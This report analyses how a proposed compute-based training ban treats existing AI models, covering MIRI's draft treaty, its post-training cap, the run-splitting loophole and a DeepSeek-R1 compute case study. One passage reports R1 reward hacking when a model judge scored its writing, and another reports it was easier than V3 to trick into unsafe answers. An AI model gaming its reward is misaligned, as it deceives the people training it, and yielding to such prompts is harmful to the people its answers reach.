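# Exempting existing AI models from a compute-based training ban: continued use, further post-training and how to limit both

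## Why a ban on large training runs must deal with models that already exist

A compute-based training ban forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a fixed amount of computation. No country has one in force. One detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States, China and as many other states as possible would ban new training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training.

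When such a treaty took effect, companies would already be running, selling and giving away models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Some took only a few times that much. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and anyone can download either. Others used a hundred times as much. The treaty would outlaw new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but the states behind it would still have to decide whether holders of existing models may keep using them. They would also face the harder question of whether holders may keep training them.

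### What a training run leaves behind

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure and set by training. For language models, most training has traditionally happened in the first stage, pre-training. The model predicts the next token (a short word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. The finished weights are stored in a file, which the owner can copy, publish or rent out access to. The model can then run on a computer far smaller than the cluster used to train it.

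Post-training is any training that comes after pre-training. One form, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In another, reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Inference is running the model with its weights fixed, as when someone asks a chatbot a question.

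Inference and training overlap, because a reinforcement learning run spends much of its computation generating attempts, which is inference. This complicates inspections under the plan by Scher and colleagues, in which monitoring AI chips starts with distinguishing inference on existing models from training new ones.

### Counting the computation

FLOP measures a total number of operations, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a week would take about 5,300 of these chips running at full speed.

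An outsider who does not know what hardware a developer used can estimate the total from the model's design:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and the training algorithm uses about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

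Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 38 times the limit in the MIRI draft and agrees with the figure from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N must be the number of parameters used per token. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters as N would make the estimate 18 times too high.

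### How many models are already over the line

Published counts omit the newest models. Epoch AI's list, which stops at mid-2025, includes 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that Epoch thinks fall below that level but cannot rule out. Two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number likely to be above 10^23 at 324 or more. The number above 10^24, the level that matters for the MIRI draft, must have been between 33 and the low hundreds at that time.

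The number is certainly higher now. In the same 2025 projection, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the proposed limit. Newer models may well have used more. Developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so outsiders have less and less information for estimating training compute.

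These estimates are often too rough to show whether a model exceeds a legal limit. Epoch AI treats its "confident" estimates as accurate to within a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of thirty. A model with a confident estimate of 2 × 10^24 could therefore have used anything from about 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24, so it could fall on either side of the limit. Determining whether a model needs an exemption would often require the developer's own records.

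The counts also leave out post-trained versions. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. That is sensible for tracking large runs, but an exemption would cover more models than the counts show. Each entry stands for an original model and all its descendants, and a popular open model can have a great many descendants.

### Why proposals limit computation at all

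The people who draft these rules worry about capability, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a limit on capability would be ideal. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. Developers plan how much computation a run will use in advance, so a regulator can ask for the figure and refuse permission before the run begins.

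*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives three further reasons for basing a threshold on compute. First, compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws, and lower error tends to go with better performance on real tasks. Second, outsiders can check compute, because a cloud provider can see how long its chips ran without seeing the data or code. Third, compute tracks cost, so a threshold affects rich developers but not hobbyists or most universities. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs about a million dollars and would take 730 days on 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips.

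Heim and Koessler add that training compute is a hard measure to cheat. A developer can tune a model to do well or badly on a particular test, but using less compute with the same training method produces a weaker model. As methods improve, a given level of capability takes less compute. MIRI cites an estimate that this requirement falls about threefold each year, and its draft restricts research on algorithms partly for that reason.

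None of this is an argument for a ban, and Heim and Koessler did not intend one. They call training compute a very crude proxy for risk because it is loosely related to prediction error, which is loosely related to capability, which is loosely related to risk. They want thresholds to be used as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and what happens next would depend on tests of the model itself. They also think stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Existing law mostly follows this pattern. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), legislators use training compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

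MIRI, by contrast, attaches the strictest possible consequence, a ban, to a low threshold. It argues that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take, and that setting the threshold too high could be an irreversible mistake, while setting it too low would only mean forgoing benefits. Whether that is persuasive depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is and how bad it would be. But the low threshold also makes the treatment of existing models especially important. All frontier models exceed a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, whereas a threshold well above the largest existing model would leave nothing to exempt.

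The best reason for using FLOP does not apply to a finished model, because people can test it. A ban could in principle judge new runs by computation and existing models by what they can do. MIRI doubts how far such tests can be trusted, since evaluators often fail to draw out a model's full abilities and test results may not carry over to real use. Still, tests give a regulator at least some direct evidence about an existing model, which is unavailable for a planned one.

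### What the measure misses

Pre-training compute is a poor guide to how a model changes afterwards. Heim and Koessler reported that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They still recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, so leaving it out barely changed the total.

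That was reasonable in 2024 for a rule meant to pick out large new models, but it leaves a loophole in a ban that exempts existing ones. Suppose an existing model was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Further training worth 1% of that is 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 25 times below the limit on new runs. If this improved the model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, the middle of the range, the result would perform like a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which nobody would be allowed to build from scratch. The 1% and tenfold figures may not belong together, since some of the enhancements in that range involve no training. Still, the example shows why the size of the new run alone is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model will be.

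The advice has since changed. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommend counting all compute that directly contributes to the deployed model's weights, unless there is a specific reason to exclude some. They found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened as developers turned to synthetic data, self-play and models that do more reasoning before they answer. The best-known public example is DeepSeek-R1, which reasons much better than the base model it came from. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people saw OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a disappointment when it came out in February 2025, and that doubts about ever larger pre-training runs grew inside AI companies, though it concludes that the race to scale up is not over.

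A limit on training also does not restrict how much computation a model uses at inference. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, spends extra computation working through a problem before it replies. A user who allows a model of this type more computation per question can get better answers from the same weights.

### Four ways to treat an existing model

Governments could order owners to switch off every model above the compute limit and delete its weights. This would leave nobody with a head start and no model above the limit to improve. But it would also take away tools that people and businesses depend on, and it could not reliably eliminate copies of published weights that others have already downloaded.

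A freeze would let owners keep running an existing model but forbid them to change its weights. Inspectors would have a simple test, since any further training of the model would be a violation. But developers could no longer repair faults, including dangerous ones, and the freeze would not limit gains from using more compute for inference.

Leaving existing models unrestricted is the easiest option to negotiate, because the companies and states that own the strongest models give up nothing they already have, and inspectors have less to check. But the ban would then mainly restrict newcomers, while the owners of models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP would keep improving them until further training stopped helping.

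The remaining option is to allow further training up to a limit. The MIRI draft does this by capping post-training at 10^23 FLOP. Owners could then fix faults and adapt a model to new work, but they would not be allowed enough compute for another large run. Whoever sets the cap has to choose a number with little evidence of how much capability that amount of training adds. They also have to decide whether the cap applies to each run or to all of a model's post-training combined, since ten runs just under 10^23 FLOP add up to nearly 10^24.

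## The MIRI draft agreement: existing models stay in use, with a cap on further training

The cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is one of three limits in the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The draft has fifteen articles, with notes explaining the authors' choices. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General would maintain the definitions, coordinate inspections and oversee training runs. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

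### Three thresholds and a broad definition

Anyone could carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, without telling the authorities. Above that level, a developer would need approval for each run. The draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

| Computation in one run | Pre-training a new model | Any training of an existing model |
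|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Report and approval | Report and approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Report and approval | Forbidden |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Article II extends the usual meaning of post-training to include "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". Without those words, a developer could resume pre-training an old model on trillions more tokens of general text and claim the pre-training limit, which is ten times higher than the post-training limit. Presenting a modified model as a new one would not avoid the lower limit either, because any later run would still come after the original pre-training.

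The definition covers every existing model, including those far below 10^24 FLOP. For example, a university that trained a model with 10^22 FLOP before the cutoff date could not add 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training to it in one run, although it could apply to train a new model from scratch with that amount. This is odd but probably does little harm, and it makes inspection easier because inspectors would need to know when a model was made but not how much computation went into it.

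The draft has no specific rule for models still in training on the cutoff date. If a half-trained model counts as one "created" before the agreement, its owner could add at most 10^23 FLOP in a run. Otherwise, the whole run falls under the 10^24 FLOP limit. Either way, a frontier run would have to stop, but the owner would apparently keep whatever it had produced so far.

Article II also requires developers to count either the total number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. AI chips can perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and this rule stops developers from counting each 8-bit operation as half an operation.

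### Where the permission to use existing models comes from

Existing models can stay in use because Articles II and IV define and forbid certain kinds of training, and inference is not training. No article gives owners a right to keep using them. MIRI states the exemption most clearly in its post on thresholds, where it writes that people may go on using models created before the agreement, including those above 10^24 FLOP, and may post-train them up to the cap. The notes to Article IV make the same point less directly.

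Other parts of the draft rely on this permission. Article VII, on checking how people use AI chips, refers to "permitted inference" and "prohibited training". It would let the Technical Body limit the speed of connections between chips, because training with current methods requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. A data centre with slow connections could still serve an existing model but not train a large one. In their notes, Scher and colleagues list running old models as a permitted activity and give existing versions of ChatGPT as an example.

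Some provisions could still stop an owner from running an existing model. Article I forbids states from deploying superintelligence, with no exception for a system built before the cutoff date. It also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, which might include using an existing model to do AI research. Under Article VII, owners would have to switch off their chips, along with any models running on them, if inspectors could not get enough assurance that nobody was using the chips for prohibited work.

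A state that left the agreement would lose much more. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must help show that it will be unable to deploy "dangerous AI systems", a category that includes systems above the thresholds. It must also hand over or disable its large clusters of chips. Existing models above 10^24 FLOP appear to fall within this wording, so a state could use them only while it remained a member. This fits the paper's wider plan, which presents supervised use of AI chips as a reason to join.

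The draft agreement makes less provision for checking existing models that nobody changes. Article XIII lets the Technical Body test models that developers make through declared training or post-training, which doesn't include a model that its owner just keeps running. Yet Scher and colleagues recognise that such a model could become more useful, since someone might discover a way of prompting it that greatly improves its performance on an important test.

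The draft allows existing models to stay in use only by not banning it, so states would have no article to cite if the Executive Council decided to end that use. Amendments take effect once the Council's members agree, and other states can only make recommendations. The United States and China could therefore withdraw the exemption for everyone.

### Why the authors would allow continued use

Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, and Scher and colleagues argue that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using these models but can stop them from making large modifications. A large training run takes many chips or a very long time, so inspectors would monitor large clusters, and the draft limits unmonitored ones to the equivalent of 16 H100 chips.

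This is a good argument for exempting open-weight models, but it does not justify exempting models with private weights. A government could order a company to stop serving a private model and check its data centres. Leaving those models in use has to be justified by the other reasons given for the exemption.

One reason for the exemption is that MIRI did not think existing models were dangerous enough to require withdrawal. In 2025 it wrote that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". The qualification matters because, in the same post, MIRI noted that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. The exemption therefore depends on existing models being well short of superintelligence and unable to do much to help create it, not on their being harmless.

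Scher and colleagues accept that this could change. They write that governments would have to control inference as well as training if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, and they think the same applies to a model that could substantially automate AI development. But the draft contains no test of whether an existing model has reached either point, and no rule for what its owner must do if it has. They judged existing models as of August 2025, but the exemption would cover every model created before the agreement took effect, however capable. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote the post.

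The difficulty of inspecting how models are used is another reason to allow continued use. The authors think it is much easier to tell whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. To detect training, an inspector can look at power use, network traffic and the declared workload. To detect misuse, the inspector might have to examine what people ask a model to do, which is more intrusive and may not be reliable.

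The last reason is that current AI is useful. Scher and colleagues describe their plan as a compromise meant to preserve the safe use of existing models while preventing further advances. They considered harsher measures, such as destroying AI chips, so that a state that broke the agreement would take longer to build superintelligence. They decided that this benefit did not clearly justify such measures, because they believe inspectors can track chips and check how people use them.

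### How much training the cap allows

A limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is a smaller share of the original training compute for models that were trained with more. It is about 3% of the paper's figure for DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24 FLOP) and 2% of its figure for gpt-oss-120B, but only 0.02% of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Heim and Koessler put ordinary fine-tuning at 1% of a model's training compute. At that rate, the cap would let the owner of DeepSeek-V3 carry out a run three times the usual size, while the owner of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be limited to one-fiftieth of the usual size. A fixed cap therefore restricts the owners of the largest models most, relative to their usual fine-tuning. This is probably appropriate for a treaty meant to stop progress at the frontier, because a cap set as a percentage would allow the most additional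 training to whoever already had the biggest model.

The cap of 10^23 FLOP is a small amount of compute for a large company. A run at the cap would cost about $100,000, based on the price MIRI gives for a 10^24 FLOP run. It would take a little over a day on 1,000 H100 chips, or about 17 minutes on 100,000, based on the times Scher and colleagues give for different clusters.

The paper does not explain why the cap is 10^23 rather than, say, 10^22 or 3 × 10^23. It discusses how many operations might produce a dangerous new model, but does not calculate how much a given amount of post-training would improve an old one. It describes many of the draft's numbers as best guesses, and MIRI lists the effect of post-training compute on performance among the things researchers do not understand well.

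This uncertainty matters more for existing models than for new ones. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is supposed to keep new models less capable than today's frontier, which leaves a margin for error. An existing frontier model has no such margin, because any improvement from post-training advances the frontier. MIRI recommends keeping AI capabilities below the current frontier as a precaution, but a cap that allows any further training cannot guarantee that for models already at the frontier.

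### Ten runs below the limit

Article IV bans "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP, but this wording lets a company get around the cap by splitting its training into smaller runs. For example, a company could put an existing model through ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each starting from the weights the last one produced, and then do ten more. Each run would be under the cap, but the first ten would total 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nine times the cap and about 30% of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

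Splitting the work like this need not add much overhead. Developers already save a model's weights during training so that they can stop and resume, and they often train a model in stages.

A government that wanted to stop the company could argue that the ten runs were one. Article II defines a training run as "any computational process" that optimises an AI's parameters, and a planned series might count as a single process. The government could also cite the notes to Article II, where Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as limits on the total operations used to train an AI. But no article requires anyone to add runs together. The company would reply that Article IV sets a limit for each run, and that every run had stayed within it.

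The lack of a rule against splitting training runs is surprising because the draft agreement does address splitting up chips. Article V prohibits states from breaking up clusters to avoid monitoring, and owners from rotating unmonitored chips among sites to defeat it. Article VIII restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", but an owner can divide an ordinary run into ten parts without new research.

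The draft partly addresses this, because each of the ten runs exceeds 10^22 FLOP and would need approval. Before starting, the developer would have to report the run to the Technical Body and supply all the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and either side could refuse or demand changes. Once training began, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished version, and halt the run if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour.

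Inspectors could therefore refuse further training of a model they were seeing for the fifth time. This could be a strong check in practice, because American and Chinese inspectors would have little reason to help each other's companies evade the cap. However, the draft does not oblige them to refuse, and a developer's report need not list the model's earlier training unless the Technical Body asks for it. The two governments could also agree to approve each other's runs, and then frontier models in both countries would improve without anyone exceeding the cap.

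Runs below 10^22 FLOP are a larger gap, because they need no report, no approved methods and no consent. A hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP also add up to 9 × 10^23, and 100,000 H100 chips could complete all of them in about two and a half hours. Inspectors at such a data centre would probably notice, and the Technical Body could slow the connections between its chips enough to make training impractical. But Article IV allows runs of this size "without oversight or approval", so the inspectors would have to rely on their general powers over chips to stop runs that the training rules permit.

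### Exceptions and changes to the limits

The Technical Body could also allow training that the thresholds would otherwise forbid. Article IV mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, along with other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exception could permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption in favour of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Either member of the Executive Council could veto an exception.

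The draft does not specify how these exceptions interact with the cap on post-training. A company might want to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to adapt an existing general model to medicine. That is five times the cap, but within the range where medical projects could receive a presumption of approval. If the exception applied, the company would have a general model with a great deal of extra training, and some of the improvement might carry over to other tasks. An exception for a new model that could only read medical scans would carry much less risk. The Technical Body could distinguish between the two cases, but the draft does not require it to.

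An exception to the cap could be useful if an owner found a serious fault in a large model and could not repair it with 10^23 FLOP. The list of possible exceptions includes safety evaluations but not safety repairs. The owner would have to persuade the Director-General that the additional training was safe, and either the United States or China could block it by objecting.

The thresholds could also change. The Technical Body can propose new ones through the Director-General, who can impose a change immediately if waiting would create a security risk. An emergency change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If researchers found that 10^23 FLOP of post-training was enough to make an existing model dangerous, the Director-General could cut the cap within hours. Both the United States and China would have to agree to keep it lower after 30 days, and one of them might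 own the model in question. A lower cap would apply only to later runs, so it would not affect models that owners had already improved under the old one.

### What the research restrictions add

How much a developer can improve a model with 10^23 FLOP depends on its training methods. If post-training methods became three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI cites for AI training in general, then after two years a run at the cap would achieve what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. The cap would then limit developers far less, even if they all complied with it.

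Article VIII is meant to prevent this by restricting research into better ways of training general-purpose AI. According to the notes, the restriction covers algorithms for post-training and inference as well as pre-training. The Technical Body would classify each type of restricted research as either "controlled", which states would have to monitor, or "banned", which they would have to prohibit. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

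The list of approved methods would apply the same policy to individual training runs. MIRI expects the list to include algorithms that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones. An owner could train an existing model with a reinforcement learning method from before the cutoff date that the Technical Body had approved, but not with a better one published a year later. The list would apply only above 10^22 FLOP. Below that level, a new method would still come from illegal research, but nobody would routinely check for it.

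Scher and colleagues are especially worried about sudden improvements. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at once. They write that a comparable discovery that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would be a major risk to the agreement and might come with little warning. It would be a particular problem for the exemption because many people would already hold models above 10^24 FLOP, and anyone who learned of the method could apply it to those models.

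### Objections to the thresholds, and the 2026 versions

Some readers think the limits are too strict. One pointed out that training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP had not caused a catastrophe, and argued that the agreement should allow larger unmonitored clusters. The authors replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of threshold. They wanted to make it hard to reach 10^24 FLOP in secret, while the reader was calculating how long it would take to reach a level 500 times higher.

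The exemption rests on a premise close to the reader's, since MIRI also thinks today's largest models are safe enough to use. The draft agreement would still forbid anyone to train another model of the same size. MIRI argues that better algorithms and data would make the next one more capable, and that nobody knows how much more capable it could safely be. This argument is reasonable for new models, but it also applies to post-training an old model with better methods, so the safety of the exemption depends on how effective the research restrictions are.

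Another reader, who was sympathetic to the proposal, warned that governments would see it as extreme because the European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26, and both only impose duties on developers. The reader suspected that politicians had chosen those numbers for political convenience. A co-author replied that the team had focused on safety and hoped its analysis would help regulators who were now setting thresholds.

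A third reader objected that the limits might be far too high, because superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours of work for one H100 chip. No government could enforce a limit that low, so a sensible plan should not depend on one. MIRI cannot rule out superintelligence at 10^20 FLOP, and it calls its threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement. None of these three readers questioned the separate cap on post-training, even though MIRI offers less support for it than for the other two limits.

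MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement keeps all three thresholds unchanged and adds no rule for combining runs. It leaves out the explicit permission to keep using existing models, but it is a short, informal guide, and MIRI does not present the omission as a change of policy. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. In the abstract, Scher and colleagues still promise to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications" and say the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". They repeat their warning that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective.

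## DeepSeek-R1: how much capability post-training adds, and at what compute

Scher and colleagues set their post-training cap at 10^23 FLOP without calculating what a developer could achieve with that much compute, and other proposals offer little to compare the cap with. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the proposals give figures, and only the MIRI draft forbids post-training above a stated amount.

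DeepSeek-R1 is the best public test of the number. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made by further training V3-Base, the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the method, the scores at each stage and the chip time. R1 is no longer close to the frontier, but DeepSeek published an unusually full record of how it improved a finished model.

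### How the training worked

DeepSeek made two reasoning models from V3-Base. It trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. R1's training process was longer, reused some of R1-Zero's answers, and produced a model that wrote more readable answers and did better on general tasks.

The reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model answers the same question 16 times. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
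2. A program scores each answer by fixed rules. In mathematics it checks the final answer against the known one. In programming it runs the code on test cases. The model also earns credit for setting out its reasoning in the required format.
3. The program compares each score with the average for the group.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it become less likely.

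The comparison in the third step is a short formula:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the score of one answer, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 scores. Suppose 4 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

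The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before this method can make it do so often. A group of 16 attempts has about a 93% chance of containing at least one right answer if the model succeeds on 15% of attempts, but less than a 2% chance if it succeeds once in a thousand.

The algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could still end up far from where it began.

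GRPO needs less compute than an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which usually trains a second model of about the same size to predict scores. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. It also needs no worked solutions written by people, only questions whose answers a program can check.

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit. Both the scores and the length of the answers jumped at that point.

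DeepSeek trained R1 from V3-Base, not from R1-Zero's weights. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of R1-Zero's answers, which staff and other models had rewritten to make them readable, and then ran a round of reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 samples of correct reasoning, added 200,000 samples of other kinds, and fine-tuned the original V3-Base on the whole set. A final 1,700-step round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

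### What happened to the scores

V3 in the table below is V3-Base with ordinary post-training for use as a chatbot. Guo and colleagues did not publish coding scores for V3-Base, so the table uses V3 as the starting point for coding. V3-Base's 15.6% on the mathematics competition is the score at the start of R1-Zero's training.

| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (US school mathematics competition) | 15.6% | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
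| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | – | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | – | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | – | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | – | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.1% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the share of AIME problems solved at the first attempt fivefold. When R1-Zero answered each problem 16 times and a program took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%. R1 matched the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for o1, then among the strongest reasoning models. An owner of V3-Base under an exemption could therefore have turned an ordinary model into a leading one, at least in mathematics, without any new pre-training.

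Memorised answers could explain part of this gain. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics tests from the pre-training data, but its filter could not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because its problems appeared after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of them and V3 solved 22%, so most of the improvement is real.

The gains were uneven. R1's Codeforces rating was almost 900 points above V3's, while its score for repairing real software rose by only 7 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software repair because testing each repair takes a long time, and they expected later versions to do better. Writing poses a different problem because no program can reliably score it. When DeepSeek used another model as the judge, R1's scores from that judge rose while its programming got worse, which is known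 as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used such scores only in the last 400 training steps.

R1 was also easier to trick into harmful answers than V3. When Guo and colleagues tested both models with prompts designed to do this and no outside filter, V3 gave unsafe responses 36% of the time and R1 86%. They also warn that better reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable. A cap on FLOP limits the weakening of safeguards only indirectly, since a developer can weaken them with very little training.

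### Estimating the computation from chip time

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 NVIDIA H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. R1 took another 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour, compared with about $6 million for the base model. The total leaves out earlier experiments with a smaller model, which ran on other chips. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek first disclosed the $294,000 figure in the supplement to the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in 2025.

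Chip-hours set an upper limit on FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the top speed of an H800 at 1.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, 147,000 chip-hours would yield 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Training reaches only a fraction of top speed, called utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI estimates that utilisation was about 23% when DeepSeek pre-trained V3.

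| Utilisation | R1-Zero (101,000 hours) | R1's later training (41,000 hours) | Everything (147,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 10% | 5 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^22 |
| 2% | 1.1 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^22 |

The whole project would thus have used nearly twice MIRI's cap if the chips ran as efficiently as in pre-training, and less than the cap if utilisation was below about 13%. The result also depends on what counts as training. In Epoch AI's formula for R1-Zero, half of the computation goes to generating answers and half to learning from them. If a law treated the generation as inference, the highest estimate in the table would fall to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the cap. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), another proposal for limits on training, would avoid this by also counting computation used to prepare fine-tuning data.

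### Estimating it from the number of answers

The other method is to count the tokens that the model produced and learned from. Epoch AI did so soon after R1's release, using this formula:

C ≈ answers × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

The calculation uses 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, rather than the 6 used for pre-training, because the model must first generate each token and V3's design makes generating long answers unusually compute-intensive. V3 has 37 billion active parameters. Epoch AI used charts in the paper to estimate that training ran for 8,000 steps and that answers averaged 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek had not yet said how many answers it used per step, so Epoch AI assumed 65,536, a figure from the company's earlier work, and called this its biggest source of uncertainty. It estimated that training R1-Zero took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about six times the cap.

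That estimate was much too high. DeepSeek later gave the number of answers per step as 512, which is 1/128 of the number assumed in the estimate. The published 101,000 chip-hours also could not yield 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, even at the top speed that Epoch AI assumed. Scher and colleagues use Epoch AI's data, and their estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, compared with 3 × 10^24 for V3, probably includes the same overestimate.

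With the published settings, R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers over its 10,400 steps. Epoch AI estimates that answers averaged around 4,000 tokens for most of the training and 8,000 by the end. At those lengths, the formula gives between 6 × 10^21 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Running each answer through the reference copy would add about a quarter. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the formula would give only 6 × 10^22 FLOP, though the model's attention mechanism would raise the actual compute for such long answers above that.

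The two methods disagree by about a factor of ten, and the published information does not fully explain why. For both to be right, the chips must have run at 1% to 3% of their top speed. Reinforcement learning wastes a lot of chip time because the model generates tokens one after another and the system has to wait for the longest answers and for programs to check code. But Epoch AI considered figures of about 5% unrealistic for this training. DeepSeek may also have generated answers it did not use.

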